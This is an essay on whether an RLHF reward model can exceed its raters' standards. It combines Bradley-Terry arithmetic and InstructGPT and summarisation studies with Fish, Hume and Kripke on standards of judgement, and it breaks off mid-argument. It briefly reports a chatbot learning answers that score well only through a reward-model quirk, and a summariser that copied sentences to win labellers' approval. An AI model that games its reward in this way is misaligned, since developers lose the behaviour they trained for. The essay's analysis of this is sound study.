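# Can a reward model exceed the standards of the raters who trained it?

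## What does a reward model learn, and what would it mean to exceed its raters?

A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, called a score. The higher the score, the more likely people are to prefer that answer. Developers of AI chatbots build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers pay people to make many thousands of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train the chatbot further. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

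Raters are often a small group working from one set of instructions. If a reward model learns only from them, it may only reproduce their opinions, including their mistakes. But a model fitted to many people's choices might instead smooth out their lapses, or reveal something none of them could put into words. Which is right depends largely on what the fitting does and what counts as doing better than the raters.

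Automatic scores for text are older than RLHF. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems to raise a score, as Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. The score counted the words that a system's text shared with a human-written reference, and training on it tended to produce text that scored high but read badly. Christiano and colleagues used human judgements to train systems for games and robots in 2017. Leike and colleagues proposed dedicated models of human preference in 2018, and by 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had applied the idea to summaries.

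### From raters to a trained chatbot

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators rank possible outputs. If several people ranked the same output, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. They then use the rankings to build a reward model that can score any output. Finally, they use its scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

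*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and selected them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts yielded many comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most of them labelled by only one contractor each.

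Collecting such labels has since become a business. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with long instruction documents and an early calibration period whose data the buyer may mostly discard. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer they preferred. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be good, or even correct, as long as it is better than the alternative. AI systems now supply some of the labels, though nobody outside the companies knows how many they supply for the latest models.

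The reward model starts as a base model, which is a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Developers replace its last layer, which produces words, with a small one that produces a single number. They then adjust the whole model until its scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

After that, training can continue without the raters. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards whatever scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the chatbot's starting point. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one purpose of the penalty is to keep the text within the range where the scores remain valid. Without it, the chatbot can learn to produce answers that score well only because of a quirk in the reward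 model.

### The arithmetic of twelve tutors

Suppose that twelve tutors from one writing programme compare short stories in pairs. Their handbook tells them to choose the story that works better as a whole. They judge many pairs in an afternoon, and occasionally one of them is too tired to read the last page properly. All twelve also favour restrained endings, a taste they picked up in the same seminars. They prefer a story that stops on a half-finished gesture to one that closes on a deathbed reconciliation, however carefully the writer has prepared the reconciliation.

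Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If stories A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving one half. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert notes. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, not as an absolute measure.

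Now let nine of the twelve tutors prefer A, and write $d$ for the difference in scores. Fitting the model means finding the $d$ that makes the twelve recorded choices most probable, which amounts to maximising

$$9 \ln \sigma(d) + 3 \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr).$$

The slope of this expression is $9 - 12\,\sigma(d)$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(d) = 9/12$, so the model predicts A with a probability of 75 per cent, and the fitted difference is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, about 1.10. Greater confidence makes the fit worse. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the tutor's choice. It averages 0.56 at the fitted difference, 0.69 at a difference of zero and 0.80 at a difference of 3.

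More generally, if $k$ of $n$ raters chose A, the best possible fit on that pair predicts A with probability $k/n$, the same frequency with which the group chose it. The expression includes every rater's choice but not whether that choice was right. Even if the three tutors who chose B were the only ones who had read the last page, the fitted difference would still be $\ln 3$ in favour of A.

This assumes that one scale can reproduce all the frequencies at once, which it often can't. Differences in score add up, so if A leads B by $\ln 3$ and B leads C by $\ln 3$, the formula gives A a 90 per cent chance of beating C, whatever the tutors would say about that pair. Their preferences might even form a cycle, with nine of the twelve preferring A to B, nine B to C, and nine C to A, because the prose decides one comparison, the plot another and the ending the last. The best fit then gives all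 three stories the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of methods for learning from preferences, reports that human preferences do contain such cycles, for much the same reason. In the accompanying *Lecture 8*, Lambert cites a classical theorem that sets out the conditions under which one number can represent a person's preferences, and says that essentially none of them hold in RLHF, where preferences drift even during labelling.

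Real pairs also get very few verdicts. When only one rater judges each pair, the observed frequency is one out of one, and a model that matched it exactly would push the difference between the two scores towards infinity. Developers guard against this, most commonly by making only one pass through the data. The fit instead approximates a frequency across similar pairs, such as how often raters chose a quiet ending over a loud one. If a reward model ever does something other than repeat its raters, it does so through this pooling, because a single pair provides only the recorded choice.

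### Verdicts, standards and error

A verdict is one rater's recorded choice in one comparison. A standard is the set of criteria that verdicts are supposed to apply. For the tutors, it is whatever the handbook means by a story that works as a whole. Verdicts fall short of the standard for ordinary reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people label under instructions, in a particular culture and short of time. A labeller may also reward a wrong answer for its confidence.

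Some of these misses cancel out and some don't. Let $q$ be the amount by which A beats B on the standard, with $q$ negative if B is the better story. What moves tutor number $i$ is not $q$ itself but

$$q + b + e_i.$$

The last term is random error, caused by things like a skimmed page, a headache, or a character who reminds the tutor of a cousin. It varies between tutors and from hour to hour, and it favours A as often as B. The middle term, $b$, is shared error, which is the same for all twelve tutors and here favours whichever story ends more quietly. Averaging over $n$ tutors whose random errors are independent divides the random part by $\sqrt{n}$, leaving about 29 per cent of it with twelve tutors and less than 3 per cent with 1,200, but it does not reduce the shared part.

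The fitted scores include $b$. If the random errors follow a logistic distribution of unit scale, the proportion of tutors who choose A approaches $\sigma(q+b)$, and the fitted difference approaches $q+b$. If a story with a loud ending is better than the other story by 0.5 on the standard, but the shared taste counts against it by 1.2, its fitted score will be about 0.7 lower. About a third of the tutors would still choose it, and hiring a hundred more from the same programme would only make the estimate of that 0.7 gap more precise.

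Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, where Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, and did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from its source 71 per cent of the time for the Reddit posts and 98 per cent for the news. Labellers nonetheless preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96 and 84 per cent of cases. The researchers saw this as a problem, because they had wanted the model to learn one notion of quality and the labellers had evaluated another, possibly because checking for copied sentences is quick. The labellers were still rewarding something useful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection for accuracy, the copying model got 26 and 29 right, against 8 and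 19 for a model trained on the human-written summaries. But copying left out part of summarising, which is putting things in fewer and different words.

Raters can also share an error because of their instructions. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

When twelve tutors split nine to three between A and B, we can't tell from the split which kind of error caused it, or whether there was any. Nine tutors might always choose A and three always choose B, or each of the twelve might choose A three times in four. One round of verdicts can't separate these cases, but showing the tutors the same pair again a fortnight later would. If three tutors choose B every time, they may be applying a different standard rather than making a mistake.

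### What the raters are there to do

Whether a departure from the raters' judgments counts as an error depends on the raters' job, which developers seldom spell out. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters try to choose as the system's designers would, so a designer who disagrees with a choice can overrule it. Under evidence, the raters' choices are evidence about something the designers want to know, either a matter of fact or what some community believes and values. Under authority, the raters' choices bind the designers even when those choices are wrong, because the raters, like a small legislature, are a representative group with the standing to settle the matter.

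The meaning of disagreement among annotators depends on their role. If they are standing in for the designers, disagreement is noise around one target. If they are providing evidence about a fact, a majority vote is defensible, since many independent judges who are each right more often than not are jointly more reliable than one. If they are providing evidence about a community's values, the split is the finding, and a majority vote discards it. If they have the authority to decide the matter themselves, there is little reason to expect them to agree, and how to count their votes becomes a question of fairness.

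For Coyne, the choice between these roles depends mainly on the kind of standard involved. Some standards hold regardless of what anyone believes, such as the correct dose of a medicine. Others consist in what a community believes or values, and Coyne's example is whether an expression is offensive. On some questions, reasonable people go on disagreeing and neither kind of standard settles the answer. Treating annotators as evidence makes no sense there, but treating them as extensions or authorities still might.

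InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role on this scheme, because its makers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But they also asked applicants to rate their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which fits the evidence role better. And they told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne thinks such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. If so, some of what looks like random error comes from annotators conscientiously applying different standards.

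If the programme wants a machine that marks stories as its tutors do, their taste for restraint is part of the standard, and $b$ is not an error. If it wants to know which stories will move readers in general, the same taste may be a serious error, and the tutors are perhaps the wrong people to ask. There is a further dispute about whether a story's merit depends on anything beyond some interpretive community, Stanley Fish's term for people who share learned habits of reading.

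### Four ways to exceed a rater group

A reward model could exceed the tutors in one respect but not in another. The table separates four senses of "exceed", with correctness split into two versions because they need different tests. The yardstick is the standard against which both the model and the tutors are measured.

| Sense | What it would look like with the tutors | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
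| More consistent | The model matches the tutors' settled view more often than a single tutor does | Pooled or repeated verdicts from the same tutors |
| More correct, on reflection | It puts a well-prepared loud ending above a weak quiet one, and the tutors come to agree | What the tutors would accept after rereading, rested and with the arguments before them |
| More correct, by an independent fact | It marks down a plot that contradicts itself where most tutors missed the contradiction | A check that does not pass through anyone's preference |
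| Wider in reach | It predicts the choices of readers outside the programme better than the tutors' own choices do | Outsiders' verdicts on the same pairs |
| Informative about the group | Its scores reveal that the tutors mark down first-person narrators, which none of them had noticed | New verdicts, which the discovered rule predicts better than the tutors' stated criteria do |

A program that always picks the shorter story is consistent, but it doesn't apply the tutors' standard. A single tutor's verdict is a poor test of how consistently a model applies that standard, because the verdict contains random error. Ouyang and colleagues found that their InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training group 72.4 per cent of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Both figures measure agreement with single verdicts, so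 their closeness doesn't show that the models and the contractors applied the shared standard equally well. When tutors split nine to three, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches only 75 per cent of verdicts, and two tutors drawn at random agree just 59 per cent of the time (39 of the 66 possible pairings). Only a test against the pooled view could show whether the model follows it more closely than one tutor does.

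A test of a reward model's correctness is unreliable if it depends on the raters who trained the model. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since success shows only that the model has fitted those people. If the tutors grade the reward model by their usual verdicts, a model that has learned their taste for restraint will pass easily. Asking them to reread and reconsider is better but still unreliable, because a taste formed over years may survive any amount of rereading, and people can argue one another into a mistake. Checking against independent facts avoids both problems but can test fewer qualities. Someone can check whether the dates in a story add up, much as the OpenAI researchers checked summaries against their sources, but there is no independent fact that shows whether the story's ending is earned.

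Showing that a reward model predicts outsiders' judgements better than its raters do requires measuring how well the raters' own judgements predict them. These outsiders should not have been recruited for the same project as the raters. When Ouyang and colleagues held out one fifth of their labellers at a time, the reward models predicted the held-out labellers' choices 69.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those of the labellers they were trained on. However, OpenAI had recruited both groups for the same project. Suitable data are scarce because few datasets both record who gave each label and have several people judge the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes. It compares two pools of annotators who disagreed substantially on individual items yet ranked six AI models in the same order, which shows that identical rankings can hide a good deal of disagreement about individual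 answers. On a leaderboard of ten models, the same disagreement changed the order with a probability of 0.86.

Reach may be limited. Gehrmann argues that a reward model that encodes one organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse, is tied to that organisation and transfers less readily. Agreeing with more people also doesn't make a reward model correct, because readers in general might simply like deathbed scenes.

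A reward model can be informative about the tutors as a group without judging better than any of them. Even a faithful copy of their habits, including their shared error, could do this, because the programme's director can have the model score a thousand doctored stories but could hardly ask the staff to do so. The tutors' liking for quiet endings, which counts as a fault when the question is correctness, would be the discovery here. To test whether the model is informative, one could have the tutors write down their criteria, then check whether a rule drawn from the model's scores predicts their verdicts on new pairs better than those criteria do. One would also have to check that the rule describes the tutors and not the base model.

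A single score can also mislead here, because it blends the preferences of raters who differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, standard preference learning implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for the options ranked below it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that when there are several types of rater, pairwise choices alone cannot identify how the types are distributed, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. If eight of the programme's twelve raters had preferred restraint and four had secretly preferred melodrama, the scores could show a mild preference for quiet endings that none of them held.

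## Do a group's judgements answer to anything outside the group?

Whether all twelve tutors are wrong to prefer quiet endings depends on what sets the standard for judging endings. The American literary theorist Stanley Fish argued in the 1970s that every standard for judging a text belongs to some community of readers. If so, a reward model that disagrees with its raters can at most agree with a different community. David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that some people judge art better than others and that the joint verdict of these better judges is the standard, in which case all twelve tutors could be wrong.

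### The poem on the blackboard

Fish, in *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One*, describes teaching two classes in the same room in Buffalo, New York, in the summer of 1971. The first class studied linguistics and literary criticism, and he left its assignment on the blackboard, a rough column of the surnames of five linguists and a critic: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman. He had put a question mark after the last name because he couldn't remember how many n's it had.

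The second class had spent weeks on English religious poetry of the seventeenth century. Before the students came in, Fish drew a frame around the names and wrote "p. 43" above it. He told the students that the names were a religious poem of the kind they had been studying and asked them to interpret it.

They started at once. One student thought the poem was in the shape of a cross or an altar. Others read Jacobs as Jacob's ladder and Rosenbaum, or rose tree, as the Virgin Mary, whom poets often called a rose without thorns. They took Thorne as the crown of thorns and Levin as both the tribe of Levi and the unleavened bread of the exodus. Ohman could be "omen", "Oh Man" or "amen". Hayes was the only name they had trouble interpreting. The students then noticed that three of the names were Hebrew, two were Christian and one was ambiguous, which the question mark seemed to confirm. One student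 counted the letters and found that the most prominent were S, O and N.

Fish's students knew they had a poem in front of them before they found poetic features in it. People usually suppose the reverse, that readers notice such features and conclude that the text is a poem. Fish compares a definition of poetry to a recipe, because readers who have learned that poems are dense and unified will look for density and unity until they find them. He says he repeated the exercise at nine or ten universities in three countries, always with the same result, even when participants knew the names had been an assignment.

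Fish argues that seeing the names as an assignment takes as much learning as seeing them as a poem. This is his answer to the objection that the names really were an assignment and he had merely played a trick. To see an assignment, you have to know what a class is and why people would do work for it when it isn't meeting. We learned this so long ago that it no longer feels like knowledge. Calling the names just a list doesn't help, he thinks, because people also have to learn what a list is. He gives the same account of a student who raised his hand during a lecture. Everyone in the room saw a request to speak, but a younger child might have seen a request to go to the bathroom.

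### Fish's argument in four steps

Fish (1976) had already made the general argument in *Interpreting the "Variorum"*, an essay on a scholarly edition that collects centuries of commentary on Milton. The essay begins with disputes that the commentators never settled. Milton ends one sonnet by praising the man who can "spare" to enjoy certain pleasures often, where "spare" could mean either find time or refrain. One of the edition's editors, A. S. P. Woodhouse, reviewed the evidence and declared that it plainly favoured "refrain". His co-editor Douglas Bush reviewed much of the same evidence and concluded the opposite.

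Fish first proposes to study what readers go through as they read, line by line, instead of looking for a meaning in the words. He then criticizes his own analyses, which had depended on where Milton's lines end and had treated line endings as plain facts. A line is a unit only for readers who have learned to pay attention to lines, so he withdraws his claim to have described what really happens when people read.

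Fish still has to explain why different readers often read the same poem alike, and why one reader reads different poems differently. He credits interpretive communities, where most people would credit the poems. Members of such a community share strategies for reading before they open the book. Someone who has decided that *Lycidas* is a pastoral by Milton will look for shepherds, flowers and consolation, and will find them. Augustine's rule for reading scripture is an extreme case. If a passage doesn't seem to concern love of God and neighbour, the reader must treat it as figurative and keep reinterpreting it until it does. The rule can't fail, and it produced centuries of agreement.

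The argument comes to this:

1. Readers can pick out the features of a text only by means of some interpretive habit.
2. They learn these habits from other people and share them.
3. When readers agree, therefore, their agreement shows that they belong to the same community and not that they have found a fact in the text.
4. No standard, therefore, stands outside every community.

Anyone who has only the tutors' verdicts should take this seriously, because they can't use those verdicts to separate $q$, the real difference between two stories, from $b$, the tutors' shared taste. Fish goes further and argues that there is no $q$ until some community's habits create one.

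### Where the argument holds and where it slips

Readers do seem to need habits to notice anything, but it doesn't follow that the habits create what they notice. A reviewer of Fish's book in The New York Review of Books objects that, by the same reasoning, Galileo created the hills of the moon when he built a telescope that could show them. The reviewer grants that a critical strategy determines which kind of evidence counts. It may rule out the author's biography, for example, or make changes of voice important. But it can't determine what that evidence turns out to be.

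The blackboard poem contains a small example that Fish doesn't discuss. The six surnames have 36 letters. A, E, N and O appear four times each, but S appears only three times, as often as H. If "prominent" meant frequent, the student had miscounted, or had stopped counting after finding "son", a word expected in a Christian poem. The class's training explains why anyone would count the letters of a poem and why "son" was worth finding. But it didn't determine the number of S's, and any classmate could have corrected the total. Fish could answer that spelling and counting are conventions too. They are, but people who have adopted those conventions can't choose the result of the count.

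The trouble with Hayes supports the same conclusion. Fish calls it "a fact not without consequence" and sets it aside. He insists that his students could have made a religious poem out of any list, and as proof he offers names from the Kenyon College faculty: Temple, Jordan, Seymour, Daniels, Star and Church. Several of these already have religious associations, so they are an easy test. A better one would draw names blindly from a telephone directory and record how much effort each list took. If some lists took more effort than others, the readers' habits would explain what they looked for but not why it was easier to find in some lists.

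The least controversial step is the claim that people learn their habits from others, but it covers very different cases. The critic Michael Bérubé makes this point in a 2004 essay. A reader quoted it in the comments on a 2017 blog post by Underwood, a literary scholar who works with statistical models and accepts Fish's account of communities. Bérubé agrees that all reading is interpretation, but he says some of it is low-level and hardly contested, such as recognizing the letter "e", while some is as elaborate as Fish's own book on *Paradise Lost*. Many cases fall in between, and people can argue about where each belongs.

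Fish already answers this in the blackboard lecture. He concedes that the ideas needed to see a list are "available to almost everyone", but says that people still had to learn them, and that letters and marks on paper also depend on some system of intelligibility. This defends his claim that nothing is free of interpretation, but some habits of interpretation are still more widely shared than others. That matters a good deal in practice, because when almost everyone shares a habit, almost anyone can use it to check the work of a small group.

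The inference that agreement comes from group membership is weaker. Fish's story shows that shared training can produce agreement about a poem that nobody wrote, but not that agreement never has another cause. Unlike the first class, the second had been reading religious verse, and their professor had also told them that the text was an example of it. The review even suggests that sophisticated students may have been humouring him. To separate the effect of training from that of the text, one would need people with different training to read the same text without being told what it was. If they agreed, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to membership.

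Fish could reply that they must then belong to some larger community, but then it's unclear how anyone can tell where a community ends. In another comment under Underwood's post, a reader observes that psychoanalytic critics don't share a single reading of *Hamlet*, and asks what these communities are in the real world. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, Fish allows for communities within communities, whose members continually redraw the boundaries. An article that excites the editors of one journal will distress the editors of another. Much later, interviewed by Parker in *Stanley Fish*, he added that a shared interest, such as being *Star Wars* fans, isn't enough to make people a community. Members are people whose education and practice have changed what they see when they look around a room.

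That is a helpful description but not much of a test. In the 1976 essay, Fish accepts that nobody can prove membership, since any proof would itself need interpreting. Members have only a nod of recognition from one another. But if agreement is the only sign of a community, membership does very little to explain why people agree. A pool of raters avoids this problem because contracts determine who is in it. Researchers can find out how much its members agree, and whether outsiders agree with them, without using agreement to decide who belongs.

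### How a community changes its mind

Communities also change their standards, and it is not obvious how they could if their habits determine everything they see. Meisel (2010), in *kingdom of doublethink*, a review of one of Fish's later books, notes that this question preoccupies Fish. In that book, Fish holds that "we can never be at any distance from the knowledge we need" and that no conscious effort can really undo the assumptions behind what we do. People in that position would seem unable to criticise themselves.

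Fish replies that a group's members can criticise some of their conventions as long as they leave others in place. His example is criticism that concentrates on the reader's experience. An influential essay by W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had condemned this as a fallacy, and for a time a reviewer could dismiss a book by showing that its author had committed it. Twenty years later the approach had its own newsletter and workshops at the profession's main convention. Its supporters had used the prohibition as their starting point. Fish made his name by arguing that a poem is what it does, which Wimsatt and Beardsley had warned was a confusion.

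The tutors could do something similar. Under their handbook, a story should work as a whole. One of them might point out that they keep marking down deathbed scenes that the writer has carefully prepared, simply because the scenes are loud. The others could accept this without leaving their community, because it rests on a criterion they already hold. Fish can therefore allow that a group is wrong by its own standards, even when most of its members have made the same mistake for years.

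In another example, Fish concedes more than he seems to intend. The critic Norman Holland had said that nobody could seriously find an Eskimo in William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily". Fish agrees that nobody would accept such a reading now, but he imagines someone discovering a letter in which Faulkner confided that he had always believed himself to be an Eskimo changeling. Scholars, he says, would soon be finding Eskimo meanings throughout Faulkner's work. Fish takes this to show that the limits on interpretation lie in the community and not in the story. The community's habits do explain why a letter from the author would carry such weight, but not whether there is a letter in the archive or what Faulkner wrote in it. Here too, people's conventions make them answerable to something they didn't decide.

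### Hume's good judges

Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) starts from the familiar thought that there is no arguing about taste. On this view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can each feel differently about one object and all be right. But only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact can be true.

Hume thinks this is partly right, but that people stop believing it when the difference in quality is large. Anyone who called the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. He says the same of anyone who called John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, but many critics would now rank Bunyan higher. Fish could explain this change by saying that one community has replaced another, and Hume by saying that later readers got over a prejudice of his time. We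 can't tell from the change alone which of them is right.

For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have sound sense and delicate perception, have practised on the art in question, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. We take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, and he thinks beauty works in much the same way. Hume also speaks of general rules of art, and *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* treats the rules and the joint verdict as two standards whose relation needs explaining.

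Critics have often complained that this is circular. On this view, good works are the ones that good judges approve. But if judges become good by practising on good works and comparing them, we can't recognise a good judge until we know which works are good. A writing programme would have the same problem if it hired tutors for their taste in stories and then cited those tutors to prove that its favourite stories were the best.

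The philosopher Peter Kivy replied that some of the qualities can be seen outside art. We can often tell whether people have good sense, notice small differences or are free from prejudice without first deciding which poems are good. Hume himself borrows an example from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong lies at the bottom.

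The key shows that both men could detect something the others had missed, whether or not anyone agrees about the wine, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. The reply therefore gives us a way to find perceptive judges, but we still need a reason to think that what they enjoy is better. Hume's reason is that human beings are made alike and come to agree when nothing interferes.

He also has a way to identify good works without consulting a panel. In a passage reprinted in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, he says that later generations and foreigners see a fashionable writer's faults plainly, whereas admiration for a real genius grows the longer and more widely people read him. This at least weakens the circle, though it works less well if each generation learns what to admire from the previous one, as Fish would point out.

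Even Hume doesn't expect complete agreement. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. Good judges who differ in temperament, or in the customs of their time and country, can have different favourites and no way to settle which is better. Some of what the tutors share may be a harmless preference of this kind.

### What a rater pool adds

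Fish says that the rules of literary criticism are "nowhere" written down. People pick them up as students, and one of his students boasted that she could win approval in any literature class by running through a few standard routines. Companies that hire raters deliberately create an interpretive community, and try to do it faster, with long instructions, a screening test and a period of calibration.

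Raters' habits remain as important when the rules are written down. Fish argues that directions for reading work only for people who already have the strategies for following them. "Choose the story that works better as a whole" is nearly useless advice to someone who has never discussed how a story works. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers also answered their contractors' questions, which taught the contractors how to read the instructions.

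Screening makes agreement still harder to interpret. Wayne Booth, another critic, reported that he had never met a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* who missed the jokes against Mr Collins, the pompous clergyman who proposes to the heroine. Fish replied that nobody who sat through Booth's classes was likely to hold the values that would make Mr Collins admirable, or to feel free to hold them. OpenAI chose its contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, so some of the agreement it later measured among them may have come from the hiring.

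The company uses its researchers' preferences to identify good raters, then uses those raters' preferences to identify good answers. Hume's critics would recognise this circle. It is harmless if the raters only stand in for the researchers. But if their preferences are meant to be evidence of which answers are good, the company needs an independent check, like the key in the cask. It could plant a false date or a contradiction in some of the test answers and hire the people who notice. This would select careful raters without favouring those who share the researchers' taste, though it would do little about a taste that all the careful applicants shared.

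### More correct by whose standard?

In a follow-up to his 1976 essay, Fish said that his approach relieved him of "the obligation to be right" and required him only to be interesting. If he meant that generally, no model could be more correct than its raters, because there would be nothing to be correct about. He later took a more moderate position, telling Parker that members of a community can and usually must judge things right or wrong by its norms, but that they can't find an impartial norm to settle disputes between communities.

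On this later view, a reward model could be more correct than any one tutor, and even than the usual majority, if the tutors' own norms supported it. They might look again at the well-prepared deathbed scene and admit that the model had applied their handbook better than they had. But if they reread that story, heard the arguments and still preferred the quiet story, Fish would have no grounds for calling the model more correct. Readers elsewhere might agree with the model, but they would be applying another community's standard.

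On Hume's view, the model could be right even then, because all twelve tutors might share a prejudice. But to claim that it was right, someone would have to show that its ranking matched that of better judges, not just different or more numerous ones. A company that wants to release a chatbot this year can't wait for the judgement of later generations. Perceptive readers from several traditions would be a reasonable substitute, if their agreement didn't come from similar training.

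The two views are much closer on questions of fact. Fish maintains that even science has no foundation outside its own practices, and he doesn't rule out scientists one day accepting intelligent design. But he thinks the standards of science change far more slowly than those of criticism. He also tells Parker that some yardsticks are so well established that they stand in for objective ones and "work quite well". The tutors are a small community, so their judgements can be checked against a yardstick from outside it, such as a calendar, even if that yardstick depends on a wider community.

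Suppose a character dies in March and dances at a wedding three months later, and ten of the twelve tutors miss it. If a reward model marks the story down for this, anyone can confirm from the dates that it caught something those tutors overlooked. But the dates don't establish that the story is worse, because an admirer might say it was a ghost story all along.

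## Is learning from labels circular?

Even if something outside a group determines whether its standards are right, a model trained only on the group's choices may have no way to learn it. Writing about supervised learning in July 2017, Underwood imagined a critic raising this objection to his own method: "The algorithm can only reproduce a category someone else already defined!" In supervised learning, people label examples and an algorithm looks for a pattern that predicts the labels. Developers train reward models in much the same way, with raters' verdicts as the labels, so the objection applies to them too.

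Set out in steps, the charge is this:

1. A group of readers decides which examples belong to a category.
2. The algorithm learns about the category only from those decisions.
3. Whatever it finds therefore comes from the group.
4. So it can only hand the group's own category back.

Step 2 leaves out the text of the books, which the algorithm receives along with the labels and which may contain patterns that the readers never noticed. "Defined" is also too strong a word for what the readers did. Librarians could label a novel as science fiction without a settled definition of the genre. According to Public Books' *Why an Age of Machine Learning Needs the Humanities*, dozens of twentieth-century critics spent years trying to define science fiction before conceding that the phrase had meant different things at different times.

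Underwood agrees with the critic that supervised learning is circular, but says that all interpretation of history is circular in the same way and that it "never merely reproduces its starting point". Researchers can discover that some books resemble the labelled ones more closely than others do, and they can check whether a model of one community's responses matches a model of another's. By studying a model alongside some of the texts, they can often draw careful, provisional conclusions about why the readers chose as they did.

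Underwood also thinks it is better for the circularity to be visible, because when a model starts from labels, everyone can at least see whose judgement it started from. Topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, also depends on human judgement, although many of his colleagues preferred it partly because its results seemed free of human choices. It needs no labels, but somebody still has to decide what each group of words means. He imagines a researcher who can't decide whether to call a topic "sadness" or "Presidential put-downs", since Donald Trump often ended tweets with "Sad!" at the time.

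### What the labels leave open

There is a logical point behind this reply. Labels cover a limited number of cases, and many different rules fit those cases equally well. Suppose the twelve tutors have twenty stories, which make 190 pairs, and record one joint verdict on each of 100 pairs. Count as a rule any way of choosing a winner in all 190. The number of rules that agree with every recorded verdict is

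$$2^{190-100} = 2^{90} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{27}.$$

For any of the 90 pairs the tutors haven't judged, exactly half of these rules rank one story higher and half rank the other higher, so the verdicts alone give no reason to prefer either story.

Requiring the rule to put the stories in a consistent order would settle some of the missing pairs. But this requirement doesn't come from the verdicts, and the tutors' preferences may run in a cycle. It also wouldn't help with a twenty-first story that nobody has compared with any other.

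To judge a new story, a model has to relate it to the old ones through features they share, and here too the labels fit more than one rule. If the quieter story in every pair was also the shorter one, "prefer quiet endings" and "prefer short stories" fit the verdicts equally well. But the two rules give opposite rankings for a long story with a quiet ending and a short one with a loud ending. Which story the model favours depends on how its designers built and trained it. Computer scientists call whatever decides such cases an inductive bias, and in a reward model much of it comes from the base model.

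Taken literally, then, the charge is false. The labels don't determine how to classify unlabelled cases, so a model that scores those cases does more than return the labels. But that doesn't show it has learned what the tutors meant by a story that works as a whole, since a model that always chose the shorter story would also go beyond their verdicts. The critic can restate the charge as a doubt about whether anything entitles us to call one way of extending the labels correct.

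### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke pressed that doubt as far as it will go in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have misunderstood your own past usage. By "plus", he says, you always meant "quus", which works like this:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

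Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, the answer consistent with your past usage is 5. The sceptic's suggestion that you meant quus is absurd, but Kripke asks what fact about you makes it false.

Your past answers can't show that you meant plus, because they fit both functions. Recalling a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't help, because the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning too. Your disposition to say 125 doesn't settle the matter either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and what someone would say is different from what they ought to say. It also doesn't help that plus is simpler. Simplicity can guide a choice between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact.

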